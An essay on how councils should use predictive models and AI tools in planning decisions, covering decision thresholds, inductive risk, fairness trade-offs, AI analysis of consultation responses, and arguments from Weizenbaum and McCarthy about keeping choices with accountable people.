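A council that has agreed its goals and weights still has to act on predictions that may be wrong. Suppose the flood town has a perfectly calibrated model that estimates, for each plot of land, the probability that a house built there would flood within 50 years. One in ten of the plots it scores at 10% would flood, and its other scores match the flood rates in the same way. These scores still don't settle whether the town should allow building on the plots that score 10%. Nine in ten of those plots would stay dry, but the model can't identify which ones would flood, so the town has to treat them all alike.

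### The threshold rule

The town can make two kinds of mistake. In a false alarm, it bars building on a plot that would have stayed dry. In a miss, it permits a house that floods. Call the cost of a false alarm *F*, the cost of a miss *M* and the probability of flooding *p*. Barring the plot has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, because it is a mistake only if the plot would have stayed dry. Permitting the house has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Barring is therefore cheaper when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to:

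*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

The right-hand side is the threshold. If a false alarm costs £0.2m and a miss £0.8m, the threshold is 0.2 ÷ 1.0, or 20%. If a miss costs £3.8m, it is 0.2 ÷ 4.0, or 5%. A plot that the same model scores at 10% can therefore be built on in the first case but not in the second.

Say the town has 1,000 plots, of which 600 score 2%, 250 score 10%, 100 score 30% and 50 score 60%. If all 1,000 were built on, about 97 would flood.

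| Threshold | Plots barred | Barred, but would stay dry | Permitted, but would flood | Total cost if a miss costs £0.8m | Total cost if a miss costs £3.8m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 20 | 67 | £57.6m | £258.6m |
| 20% | 150 | 90 | 37 | £47.6m | £158.6m |
| 5% | 400 | 315 | 12 | £72.6m | £108.6m |

The two estimates of the harm from a miss could describe the same flood. The lower one might cover repairs and lost possessions, and the higher one might add the risk of a death and a year in temporary housing. Hydrologists have no special authority to decide which estimate is right.

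Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the rule in a general form and pointed out that the costs need not be money. It can be right to act on the less likely possibility, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so anyone can work out the values a threshold implies. A threshold of 20% treats a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm, and one of 5% treats it as 19 times as bad. Many standard learning methods aim for accuracy and so, as Elkan noted, implicitly use 50%, which in the flood town would treat a plot left empty as being as bad as a flooded house.

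Elkan also warned against measuring costs from different starting points. If a flood does £1m of damage to a house that brought the town £0.2m of benefit, permitting the house leaves the town £0.8m worse off than barring it. An analyst who enters the full £1m as *M* gets a threshold of 16.7% instead of the correct 20%. An older version of the rule, which *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) traces to Angstrom in 1922, avoids this error. It divides the cost of a precaution, which people pay whether or not the danger occurs, by the loss the precaution would prevent. Here that is 0.2 ÷ 1.0, or 20%.

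Analysts do not have to choose the ratio themselves. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses the same rule to decide whether a donated kidney should leave the normal sequence of offers. The study fixed seven ratios in advance, from 0.1 to 9, which gave thresholds from 91% down to 10%. A planning model could also report its results for several ratios fixed in advance.

The rule itself contains a judgement. Because it adds up expected costs, it counts twelve houses flooding on one night the same as twelve houses flooding separately over 50 years, although the town might fear the single disaster more. For cases where nobody can assign probabilities, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the option whose worst possible loss is smallest. Since £0.8m is more than £0.2m, his rule would exclude every plot with any chance of flooding. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance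 of Scientific Hypotheses*, considered Wald's rule far too pessimistic for general use. He accepted that some decisions call for such caution, but said there was no account of which ones.

### Whether an analyst can report only probabilities

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that these judgements arise within science as well as in its use. He reasoned that scientists accept or reject hypotheses that evidence never completely proves, so they must decide whether the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

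Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. The evidence may be good enough for a vet to inoculate a pet monkey but not for a doctor to inoculate a child, so a single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" would be wrong for one of them. The scientist should tell both the same probability that the batch is free of live virus and let each decide. Rudner had anticipated this reply and objected that anyone who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that kind of hypothesis either, though he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view.

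Jeffrey's reply is good advice on designing a planning tool. Suppose a plot has a risk score of 8%. If wrongly permitting a car park there costs £0.3m and wrongly barring it costs £0.2m, the threshold for barring car parks is 40%. For houses it may be 5%. A map that marks the plot "high risk" would then mislead people about the car park, while a tool that stores the 8% can be used for both decisions. The council's thresholds can be kept in a separate file, where councillors can see and change them.

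Planning decisions, however, end in categories. A plot lies inside the restricted zone or outside it, and an applicant gets permission or doesn't. If the software shows an officer only the category, its developer has in effect chosen the threshold. Replacing two categories with "low", "medium" and "high" adds a second threshold without making either visible. Even reporting a single number can involve a choice. A modeller who thinks the true risk lies between 3% and 9% may have to enter one figure, and that choice can determine whether the risk falls above or below the 5% threshold. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012) revived Rudner's conclusion on similar grounds, arguing that advisers have to make value judgements because of the form in which they must communicate results.

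A more serious difficulty comes from choices that scientists make long before they have a probability to report. Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) examines a 1978 study in which Dow Chemical toxicologists fed dioxin to rats. Pathologists re-read the same rat liver slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry, and each reading gave different tumour counts. In 1990 the seven experts could not agree on how to classify the abnormalities and resorted to majority votes. Maine relaxed its rules after that reading. Counting borderline cases as tumours risks needless regulation, while dismissing them risks harm to the public. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have fully solved the problem, because the livers of heavily dosed rats were visibly damaged.

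Flood records contain borderline cases too. If an old report mentions water in a cellar, a clerk has to decide whether it came from the river or a burst pipe. The model learns from those decisions, and analysts check its calibration against the same records. So a score of 8% can be perfectly calibrated and still depend on how cautiously clerks classified such cases.

A defender of Jeffrey could ask the modeller to mark the doubtful records and run the model both ways. That is sensible for two or three choices, but ten yes-or-no choices produce 1,024 versions of the model. The modeller could instead test each choice separately and report those that move many plots across the threshold. Jeffrey's argument about who should set the final threshold is convincing, but it does not make the probability free of value judgements. A council that receives a probability should therefore ask how the modeller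 handled the doubtful records.

### Why accuracy measures conflict between groups

Errors also fall unevenly on different places and people. Three common measures describe them:

- Precision is the share of flagged homes that really are at risk.
- Detection is the share of at-risk homes that the model flags.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of safe homes that the model flags.

Residents could reasonably ask for all three to be the same in every district, but this is usually impossible.

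Suppose two districts have 1,000 homes each, with 400 at risk in Riverside and 100 in Hilltop. In both, the model detects 80% of the at-risk homes and has 80% precision, meaning that 80% of the homes it flags are at risk. In Riverside it flags 400 homes, of which 320 are at risk, so 80 of the 600 safe homes (13.3%) get a false alarm. In Hilltop it flags 100 homes, of which 80 are at risk, so 20 of the 900 safe homes (2.2%) get one. The owner of a safe home is six times as likely to get a false alarm in Riverside as in Hilltop.

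Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave the general relationship. With *p* now standing for the share of homes at risk in a district:

false-alarm rate = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × detection

If two districts have the same precision and detection but different values of *p*, their false-alarm rates must differ. The council can equalise any two of the measures, but the third then moves apart:

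| What the council equalises | What differs | Riverside | Hilltop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and detection, both at 80% | False-alarm rate | 13.3% | 2.2% |
| Detection at 80%, false-alarm rate at 13.3% | Precision | 80% | 40% |
| Precision at 80%, false-alarm rate at 2.2% | Detection | 13.3% | 80% |

In the last row, equal false-alarm rates leave about 347 of Riverside's 400 at-risk homes without a warning.

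The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely US defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova analysed 6,150 defendants from the same data and showed how the two findings were connected. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones, so a rating that was equally reliable for both groups had to produce different error rates. She also cited estimates that a miss is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. Under the threshold rule, that range would justify a cut-off from 28% down to about 6%.

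Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. Their three conditions were calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who turn out positive, and the same for people who turn out negative. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same underlying rate of positive outcomes. The proof applies however the scores are produced, so a council would face the same conflict if it replaced the model with experienced officers.

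### Answers since the impossibility results

Some philosophers doubt that most of these measures test fairness. Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) argues that a plainly fair algorithm can fail all of them except calibration, even when the groups have equal rates. To see how error rates can mislead, suppose that 10% of homes will flood in each of two districts. In the first, those homes all stand on the riverbank, so the model can identify them. In the second, every home has the same 10% risk. At a threshold of 5%, the model gives no false alarms in the first district and flags every home that will stay dry in the second, although it has used the available evidence equally well in both. Hedden separates predictions from decisions. His argument may clear the model of unfairness, but people in the second district could still object to the council's decision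 to bar building throughout it.

*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes a study of 18 real datasets in which many models came close to meeting the competing criteria once the researchers allowed small differences. Better prediction makes this easier. If precision in Riverside and Hilltop rose from 80% to 90%, with detection still at 80%, the false-alarm rates would fall to 5.9% and 1.0%. The gap would shrink from 11 percentage points to five, but Riverside's rate would still be six times Hilltop's. The council might call this nearly fair if it looked at the difference, but not if it looked at the ratio.

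Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derived an exact relation between unfairness and accuracy. For yes-or-no outcomes, if a model is calibrated overall, the weighted sum of its miscalibration within groups and its imbalances between groups equals its mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how differently the groups are spread across the two outcomes. In the original example, the mean squared error is about 0.087. Riverside has 80% of the at-risk homes and 40% of the safe ones, a difference of 0.4, so the total is about 0.035. Fairness adjustments that leave accuracy unchanged cannot reduce this total and can only shift it from one kind of unfairness to another. In tests on the COMPAS data, methods that improved one measure tended to worsen another and increase the total. Because unfairness in one direction can cancel unfairness in the other,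 a small total does not guarantee that nobody is treated unfairly, and Elzayn and Goldin say that the identity does not determine which way of dividing the total is ethically right. They also found that the conflict between fairness measures can disappear for some outcomes measured on a scale, so a model that predicts flood depth may face a looser constraint than one that predicts only "flood" or "no flood".

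Planners have another option when people can change their behaviour. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, showed that an institution can equalise both precision and error rates by adjusting penalties or rewards until the groups behave alike. The institution may then have to attach different consequences to the same classification, such as a larger fine for one group. A council might consider this when enforcing building rules, though it would have to defend the unequal fines. The approach offers little help with a flood map, because a house stays on the floodplain however its owner behaves.

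*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) offers a method for a council that has already decided to prioritise equal precision. If the scores for each group are wrong by at most three percentage points, the method keeps the gap in precision between groups to at most six points, though error rates can still differ. The council cannot avoid choosing by writing a longer list of tests, because *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends the impossibility results from particular combinations of criteria to every finite checklist.

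### What to compute and what to choose

Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city consulted experts, tested for bias, built in safeguards and asked for the views of people the model would affect. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) reports that the city revised the model after tests showed bias. Some biases, including one against women, remained in a live pilot, and the city abandoned the system. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that examined the model, noted that the same model can count as fair or unfair depending on the measure. The tests could measure each disparity, but officials still had to decide which disparities were bad enough to stop the project.

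The flood town can leave all the arithmetic to its model under conditions in which the model has been tested. For every threshold from 1% to 50%, the model can list the plots barred, the houses likely to flood and the false alarms in each district. It can also show how these figures change if the modeller treats doubtful records differently. Councillors should decide how much weight to give a miss relative to a false alarm, because that determines how much risk future residents bear to spare landowners a loss. They should set this weight separately for houses, car parks and care homes, and vote again when a new land use appears.

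Councillors also have to decide whether to use the same ratio everywhere. Under a single threshold, a flooded house counts as equally bad in Riverside and Hilltop, but the false-alarm rates will usually differ. Raising the threshold in Riverside would reduce false alarms there, but it would also mean counting a missed flood there as less serious. Councillors might prefer to keep one threshold and pay for ground surveys in Riverside, so that owners of safe homes can show that their plots are safe. A model can estimate how many false alarms each survey would remove, but councillors still have to decide whether that is worth more than other uses of the money.

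## Hearing residents, making exceptions and using compulsion

Councillors in the flood town could set every threshold without meeting a single plot owner. Some other planning decisions require the authority to deal with a particular person, who may be objecting to a scheme, asking for an exception to a rule or facing the loss of a home. That person may know or need something that no dataset contains.

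### How a model sorts objections into themes

The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Officials traditionally read a sample, draw up a list of themes, then go through the rest marking which themes each response mentions. Consult, a tool from the Incubator for AI, does much of this with language models. It takes one consultation question at a time:

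1. The tool goes through all the answers and produces a long list of topics that come up in them.
2. It merges similar topics into a shorter list of themes, each with a name and a description.
3. Officials edit the list by splitting, merging, adding or deleting themes.
4. A language model compares each answer with the approved list and ticks every theme it finds.
5. A dashboard adds up the ticks.

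Suppose a resident writes that the new flood wall will block the river path and that dredging would work better. If the list includes "loss of access" but nothing about alternatives to the wall, the count will leave out the suggestion to dredge unless a reviewer notices it.

Evaluators usually measure the tool's ticking with an F1 score, which combines detection and precision, here for themes instead of homes at risk. If a reviewer ticks A, B and C and the tool ticks only A and B, the tool scores 0.8 out of 1 for that answer.

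*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) tests the tool on a Scottish Government consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures, which drew about 2,000 responses. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a much larger consultation on disability benefits, for which 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers. The UK government's press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* gives results for a review of the water industry. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) tests a similar tool, which the department built with the Alan Turing Institute.

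| Tool and consultation | F1, tool against people | F1, people against each other |
|---|---|---|
| Consult, cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | Not measured |
| Consult, water industry | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Consult, disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| CAT, people working without its output | 0.75 | Similar or lower, on other measures |
| CAT, people correcting its output | 0.93 | Similar or lower, on other measures |

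The design of the test probably produced some of Consult's apparent advantage in reliability over a person on the benefits consultation. Reviewers started from Consult's ticks and corrected them. If two reviewers do this independently and each changes the ticks on 20% of answers, each matches the tool on 80%. They match each other only on the roughly 64% of answers that neither changed, plus any they changed in the same way. The tool would therefore look more reliable even if it were no better than either reviewer.

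The gap between CAT's two scores, 0.75 and 0.93, suggests how much difference it makes when people see the output first. This effect may explain only part of the gap, because the tests used different questions and the people correcting the output knew the policy area. Even 0.75 is respectable for a task on which people often disagree. Consult also performed about equally well on answers from disabled and non-disabled people.

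AI tools can greatly reduce the time needed to analyse consultation responses. Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses about the water industry in around two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. MHCLG's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026) reports that PlanAI, a tool developed in Cambridge and Liverpool, took 16 minutes to summarise three local planning consultations that had taken officers 18.5 hours. MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports savings of around 90% in five more planning authorities. But some of these authorities needed two to three weeks to redact and format responses and get usable output, and Greenwich found that the tool had matched some comments to the wrong policies.

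### The objection that only one person makes

*How AI is slowing down the planning system* points out that planning officers give an issue the same consideration whether people raise it once or dozens of times. Suppose the flood town receives 3,000 letters about its wall. Most are about traffic and views, but one person writes that bats roost in the old pumping station the council plans to demolish. The dashboard would add one to its count for "wildlife", but English law protects bat roosts, and a court might quash the permission if the council granted it without considering this one.

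A respondent's point could also disappear. In the Scottish test, reviewers could label a response "Other" if it made a relevant point that was missing from the shortened list. They used the label 793 times, while the Consult tool used it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added it, they removed a label saying that the respondent had given no reason. Makinson and colleagues found that reviewers sometimes used "Other" by mistake or just to record a negative view. But the reviewers also came to think that the tool had found most of the missing points, which were then lost when its original long list was shortened.

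In the benefits consultation, reviewers marked 4.5% of answers as containing a point outside the list of themes. Incubator for AI reasonably took this as reassurance that the list had missed no common theme, but 4.5% is still about 3,200 answers. The evaluation also tested whether the tool and the reviewers ranked themes in the same order, but it left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers. In the flood town, that would exclude every point made by fewer than 150 people.

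Summaries have a similar weakness. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a study that collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether theirs was a minority view. Every model tested represented minority opinions less well than other opinions in its summaries. The order in which a model reads comments can also affect its summary, according to research cited in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026).

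CAT searches separately for rare points, labelled "golden insights". In live use it found 90% of those on the final list, but reviewers had built that list by editing CAT's suggestions after reading a random sample of responses. If reviewers read a random 200 of the flood town's 3,000 letters, they would have a one in 15 chance of seeing the one about bats. We can therefore learn little from the 90% figure about points that both CAT and the sample missed.

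A model could do better if planners asked it to search instead of count. It could go through the letters one at a time and list every factual claim that would affect the decision if true, with a link to the letter. Consult's sorting cost about half a penny per response, so this second pass should be affordable even if it costs several times as much.

Respondents can catch some mistakes. In Greater Cambridge, a tool summarises people's comments as they submit them and lets them amend the summary. Respondents can also opt out of AI summarising, and about 5% did so in a recent consultation. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes a product that analyses group discussions before participants leave the room, so they can challenge its interpretation. These checks help when a model misreads a comment, but they won't reveal that someone later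 merged it into a broader theme.

Planners will probably need more help sorting residents' letters, because residents use AI too. Planning Portal's *Planning news* (2025) reports on services that scan planning documents and write objections for a fee. These services can increase the number and length of letters, and make it harder for officers to tell what worries people. But an AI-written letter may still be right, for example about bats on a site, so officers should check a claim however it was drafted.

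The decision that an objection doesn't matter may be the one to reserve for people. The Scottish reviewers took a median of 23 seconds per response. At that rate, one person could read 3,000 responses in about 19 hours, so an officer can read everything submitted on most local schemes. That is harder with 100,000 responses, and the UK government said in 2025 that officials would soon use Consult on major consultations without reviewing each response. Officials could still read every distinct claim before dismissing any.

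The Independent Water Commission (2025), which reviewed the water industry, received 50,114 responses, 48,345 of them through four campaigns. It divided the work of analysing responses partly by who had sent them. Its experts individually analysed long submissions from bodies such as water companies and regulators, and used Consult to help find themes in written answers to its questionnaire. This was a sensible use of scarce time, but if a resident put a decisive fact in the online form, an expert was less likely to read it closely.

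### Residents who exist only in a model

Some researchers have used language models to play residents. *Large language model empowered participatory urban planning* (2024) proposed a system in which a planner agent drafts a land-use plan, resident agents react to it and the planner agent revises it. If the revision leaves too few hospitals, for example, the system sends it back. The paper suggests using such agents within existing public participation.

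Tests of how closely these agents match people have produced very different results. *Intelli-Planner* (2026) used GPT-3.5, now an old model, to rate how satisfied different groups would be with a plan. The ratings matched those of ordinary residents in 86% of 50 samples and those of planning professors in 84%. With so few samples, the true figure for residents could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 93%. The study also tested whether people endorsed the model's reasoning. People may accept a reason they would never have given themselves, so their endorsement is weak evidence of what residents would say unprompted.

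In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million public comments on US federal regulations from 2016 to 2026, asked models how proposed rules should change, and compared the answers with what people had written. Only 18–30% of the models' feedback matched real comments. Most models agreed more with government commenters than with any other group (sharing up to 68% of their claims) and least with labour unions (as little as 26%). Giving a model a persona didn't remove this skew, and the models agreed with every group less than human commenters did.

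The models criticised proposals broadly but left out most of the citations, specific details and personal experience that people supplied. Such details can affect the outcome. Spangher and colleagues estimate that, of the comments they matched to newly added provisions, agencies directly adopted wording from 26%. Federal regulations are more technical than most planning applications, so the gap between the models' feedback and people's comments might be smaller for a house extension. Some of the models' feedback that matched no human comment may also have been useful, since people can miss good points.

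A model that perfectly imitated the people who usually respond would not be enough either, because it would reproduce any imbalance in who responds. Sanchez (2026), in *What the data center votes mean for public engagement*, cites a study of 115 California cities in which people who spoke at public hearings were older, whiter, more male and more likely to own their homes than their communities as a whole.

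Simulated residents may be more useful for prompting real ones. *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) tested this in a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability, using a tool that transcribed the discussion live and suggested what absent groups might say. Participants and facilitators said it raised perspectives they hadn't considered, but found some of its contributions too general and worried about relying on it. Planners in the flood town could use the same method to identify objections that night-shift workers or tenants might have, then ask those residents directly.

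If a model had closely predicted responses to several past consultations, a council could reasonably use it to test a questionnaire or decide where to hold meetings, but not to replace the next consultation. The council would still have to ask residents to find out whether the predictions were right this time, and the model can only use what people have already recorded. If a resident has seen a bat roost but told nobody, the model may predict that someone will mention wildlife, but it can't identify the roost.

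Residents also ask questions at a hearing. Sanchez describes a proposed data centre in Palm Beach County, Florida, that first appeared on an agenda among items meant to be quick and uncontroversial. Residents objected and demanded "the real information". After a meeting of more than 12 hours in July 2026, county commissioners rejected the project by five votes to one. A model might have predicted the opposition, but it could not have required the developer to answer anyone. Even after the hearing, the public still didn't know in October who would have used the building.

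MacQuillan, in *Public policymaking*, rejects both simulated publics and AI analysis of real submissions. He argues that officials could have prevented two scandals by listening to the people affected. Australia's Robodebt scheme issued unlawful debt notices to welfare recipients, and in the Dutch childcare benefits affair the tax authority wrongly accused parents of fraud. But people had complained about both schemes long before the governments stopped them, so better listening would have helped only if someone had been obliged to act on the complaints. A simulated resident cannot complain that the council ignored her, so MacQuillan's argument is more persuasive against simulated publics than against AI analysis of real submissions.

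Planners share some of these concerns. Raymond, Nummi and colleagues (2025), in *Uses, opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in participatory urban planning*, surveyed 34 planners in Finland, who named handing decisions to computer tools among the risks. But 78% of them had never used AI in public participation, so few had much experience to judge by.

The council, not a model, should therefore decide when it has heard enough from the people a plan affects. It can publish a simulation of residents' answers as a forecast, but should never count those answers as responses from residents. It is a separate moral question whether residents are owed a hearing even when a model could predict every word they would say.

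### An extension that breaks the rule

Suppose a council limits rear extensions on terraced houses to three metres, to protect the neighbours' light. A woman who has used a wheelchair since a stroke can no longer get upstairs. She applies to build a ground-floor bedroom and shower room, which need 4.5 metres to give her space to turn. A tool like PlanAssist, which Larter and Thacker describe, could measure the drawing correctly, find the right policy and recommend refusal. An officer who visited might see that the extra 1.5 metres would darken only the neighbour's storeroom, and that without it she would have to keep washing at the kitchen sink.

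The trouble is partly that the rule uses depth as a stand-in for lost light. The council could fix that with a better formal rule. Software can calculate how much daylight each window would lose, and a limit on that loss would allow this extension. But if the window were in the neighbour's living room, the extension would break the better rule too, and someone would have to weigh the woman's need against the neighbour's light.

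The council should probably write this exception into the rule, by allowing up to five metres where a disabled resident needs the space, because such cases recur and applicants could then rely on it. But the next applicant may be the father of a child whom doctors expect to recover within two years, or a man whose disabled mother will move in only if he builds the room. Or the neighbour may be housebound and spend every day in the room that would go dark. The council can add a clause for each situation it thinks of, but the first person in a situation it did not foresee will face a rule without one.

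A broader clause, such as "unless the applicant's need outweighs the harm", would cover all these cases, but it leaves the weighing to whoever applies it, so the council has not formalised the choice. The council could now still delegate it, because a language model can read the applicant's letter, compare it with hundreds of past decisions and write a sensible answer. The model might also treat similar cases more consistently than a dozen busy officers would.

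The council would still have to decide whether a reason it had never considered should count. Accepting one applicant's reason amounts to a small change of policy, because it gives the next applicant a claim to the same treatment and takes some protection away from the neighbours. English law also forbids officials from applying a policy without considering each case.

Exceptions can favour people who write well or know a councillor, and a fixed rule protects everyone else. AI also makes it easy to write a moving letter, so a council that granted exceptions freely would soon receive many more requests. The council could ask for evidence, such as an occupational therapist's report, and publish its reason for each exception. A model could then search the published decisions for similar cases that officers had treated differently. If it found the same exception repeatedly, councillors could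 write it into the rule, and officers would have fewer cases to decide individually.

A council testing such a tool should check its decisions on unusual cases separately. If ten applications in 1,000 deserve an exception, a tool that never grants one could agree with an officer who is always right 99% of the time and still be wrong about all ten. The tool could also look for signs of needs that applicants haven't explained, such as a ramp on the drawings, and prompt the officer to ask about them. When an applicant or neighbour gives a reason for departing from the rule, a person should decide whether to accept it, while the other applications can follow the rule.

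### Taking land, demolishing homes and closing services

The woman keeps her house even if the council refuses the extension, but a compulsory purchase would take it from her. Many governments can force owners to sell land for roads, flood defences and similar projects, usually at close to market value.

Market value tends to understate what owners lose in a compulsory purchase, because most people who would accept that price could have sold already. Suppose a flood wall would save 40,000 residents £100 each and would have to be built on the site of ten houses worth £300,000 each. Ignoring construction costs, the residents gain £4m and the houses cost £3m. But if the owners would sell willingly only for £450,000 each, they lose £4.5m and the scheme does more harm than good. In an ordinary sale they could hold out for that price or refuse to sell, but under compulsion the authority decides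 what their loss is worth, even for a household that would not have moved for any sum.

The total also doesn't show how the loss is distributed. Most of the 40,000 would hardly notice £100, while ten households would lose their homes. A model can show this by listing each household's gain or loss beside the total. It may be even more useful for finding alternatives. An optimiser could search thousands of routes for the wall and perhaps find one that spares eight of the ten houses for an extra £0.5m. The authority should have to show that it made such a search before it uses compulsion.

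Demolition is hard to undo, which gives the authority a reason to wait. Suppose a council thinks there is an 80% chance that an empty block of flats is beyond economic repair. Compared with repairing the block, demolishing it gains £4m if the council is right and loses £6m if it is wrong. The expected gain is 0.8 × £4m − 0.2 × £6m = £2m, so an optimiser choosing between demolition and repair will choose demolition. If a year's survey would settle the question, at a cost of £0.5m including the delay, the council could wait and demolish only if the survey confirmed its view. The expected gain would then be 0.8 × £4m − £0.5m = £2.7m. The optimiser would recommend waiting, but only if someone had included waiting among the options.

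A good model can calculate the value of delaying an irreversible decision, so irreversibility alone is not a reason to exclude models. But it makes their mistakes harder to discover. After a council demolishes a housing block, nobody can find out whether repairs would have worked, whereas if it keeps the block and the repairs fail, it learns something it can use when deciding about the next one.

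People make these mistakes too. In 2005 the US Supreme Court allowed the city of New London, Connecticut, to take homes for a redevelopment that the city expected to bring jobs. The project collapsed, and the cleared land stood empty for more than a decade. Because officials had made the decision, the public had people to blame and laws to change, and most states later restricted such takings.

Closing a school or clinic doesn't take anyone's property, but it is hard to reverse because staff find other jobs, families move and a buyer may convert the building. The loss falls mostly on people who live nearby, especially those without a car. A model can forecast pupil numbers and calculate each child's new journey, including the few that become unmanageable. Officials have to check that the case for closure is sound. They failed to do this in Tromsø, Norway, where a report proposing school closures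 cited sources that did not exist.

For all these acts, an accountable person or elected body should make the decision to go ahead, after hearing from the people who stand to lose most. That includes judging that no less harmful alternative will do. The model's decision should not take effect unless overruled, because a family could then lose its home while an official is away. If nobody acts, no house should be demolished or school closed.

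Whether a decision legally counts as compulsion is a poor guide to whether it needs this protection. Closing a village's only clinic may do great harm even though the council needs no special power to do it, whereas compulsorily buying a metre of roadside verge from a supermarket does little. Councils could let officers approve minor compulsory purchases on a model's advice and send a decision to elected members when someone would lose a home, a livelihood or a service they cannot replace.

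## Reasons to keep a choice with people even if the model is accurate

Some reasons for keeping a choice with people depend on models missing things, such as a bat roost that nobody recorded, and better models will miss less. Suppose the flood town gets a model that misses no more than the town's best officer would and forecasts floods more accurately than the town's engineers. In blind comparisons, experienced planners usually prefer its reasoning to their own. The town can no longer afford to defend both Mill Lane, where 60 mostly elderly people live, and Quay Street, which has 40 residents and workshops employing 150. The model recommends giving up Mill Lane. It is not obvious why the council should still make the choice itself.

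### Weizenbaum and McCarthy

Joseph Weizenbaum thought people should not give computers certain tasks. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, one of the first chatbots, which imitated a psychotherapist by simple pattern-matching, and it disturbed him how quickly users became emotionally involved with it. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguished deciding, a computation that someone can program, from choosing, which takes judgement that can include emotions and other things outside mathematics (summarised in SSRC's *Computer Power and Human Reason*). He wrote that computers might even reach "correct" decisions in court cases or psychiatry, but "on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Berry, 2023, *The Limits of Computation*).

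Weizenbaum's distinction between deciding and choosing is useful in planning. An officer who applies a points table to housing applicants is deciding, while the councillors who set how many points a disabled child adds were choosing. But the distinction no longer identifies information that only people can handle, because a language model can read a letter from a widow on Mill Lane and accurately describe what she would lose.

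John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", attacked the book. In a draft of his review, McCarthy (1976) complained that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and then contradicted them. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, answered that he saw no way to limit how intelligent a computer could become. His argument was a different one:

1. Some decisions about people require an understanding that comes only from living a human life.
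2. A computer learns about the world in a different way, however intelligent it is.
3. People should therefore not give it those decisions.

McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, denied that different experience prevents understanding. He pointed to people who can neither see nor hear, yet come to understand the world much as others do. The example is weaker than it looks, because those people share bodies, families and mortality with everyone else. McCarthy (1986), in *Reply to Weizenbaum*, suggested that a program might one day know more about humans than they know about themselves, as humans know more about dogs than dogs do. This is harder to dismiss, since a vet often does know better than the dog what is good for it. But the vet gets to decide because the dog cannot run its own affairs. The residents of a town can run theirs, so a program's greater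 knowledge would not be enough reason to let it decide for them.

McCarthy also had a good practical reply. He wrote that when someone puts wrong assumptions into a program and gets wrong answers, the fault lies in the assumptions and not in rationality. That applies to many planning failures, including the fire-insurance value for Stewkley church. He also asked how a graduate student could be sure of avoiding research that Weizenbaum would call "obscene". An officer deciding what to delegate to a model could fairly ask for a clearer test.

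Weizenbaum's objection to computer psychotherapy would apply even if the program made no mistakes. He feared that it would teach patients to see themselves as objects, and he compared it to lobotomy, which "cures" some disorders but does terrible harm. McCarthy preferred to say that a lobotomy is not a cure if it destroys essential parts of a personality. On McCarthy's approach, if residents feel that a model has treated them as objects, the council should count that as a harm and compare it with other harms. Whether Weizenbaum's fear is justified is then a factual question that the council could investigate by asking residents.

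### Authority

Weizenbaum also wrote that people do not need experts to guide them on moral questions. The philosopher David Estlund later put a similar point to anyone who would let the wisest rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Seth Lazar, who works on the political philosophy of AI, argues that justifying power means asking who holds it, as well as what they use it for and how. Applied to the flood town, the argument runs:

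1. Whoever decides which street loses its defences settles what the residents owe each other.
2. Only someone the residents have authorised may settle that.
3. They have authorised the councillors and not the model.
4. The model may therefore not settle it, even if its answer is the best one.

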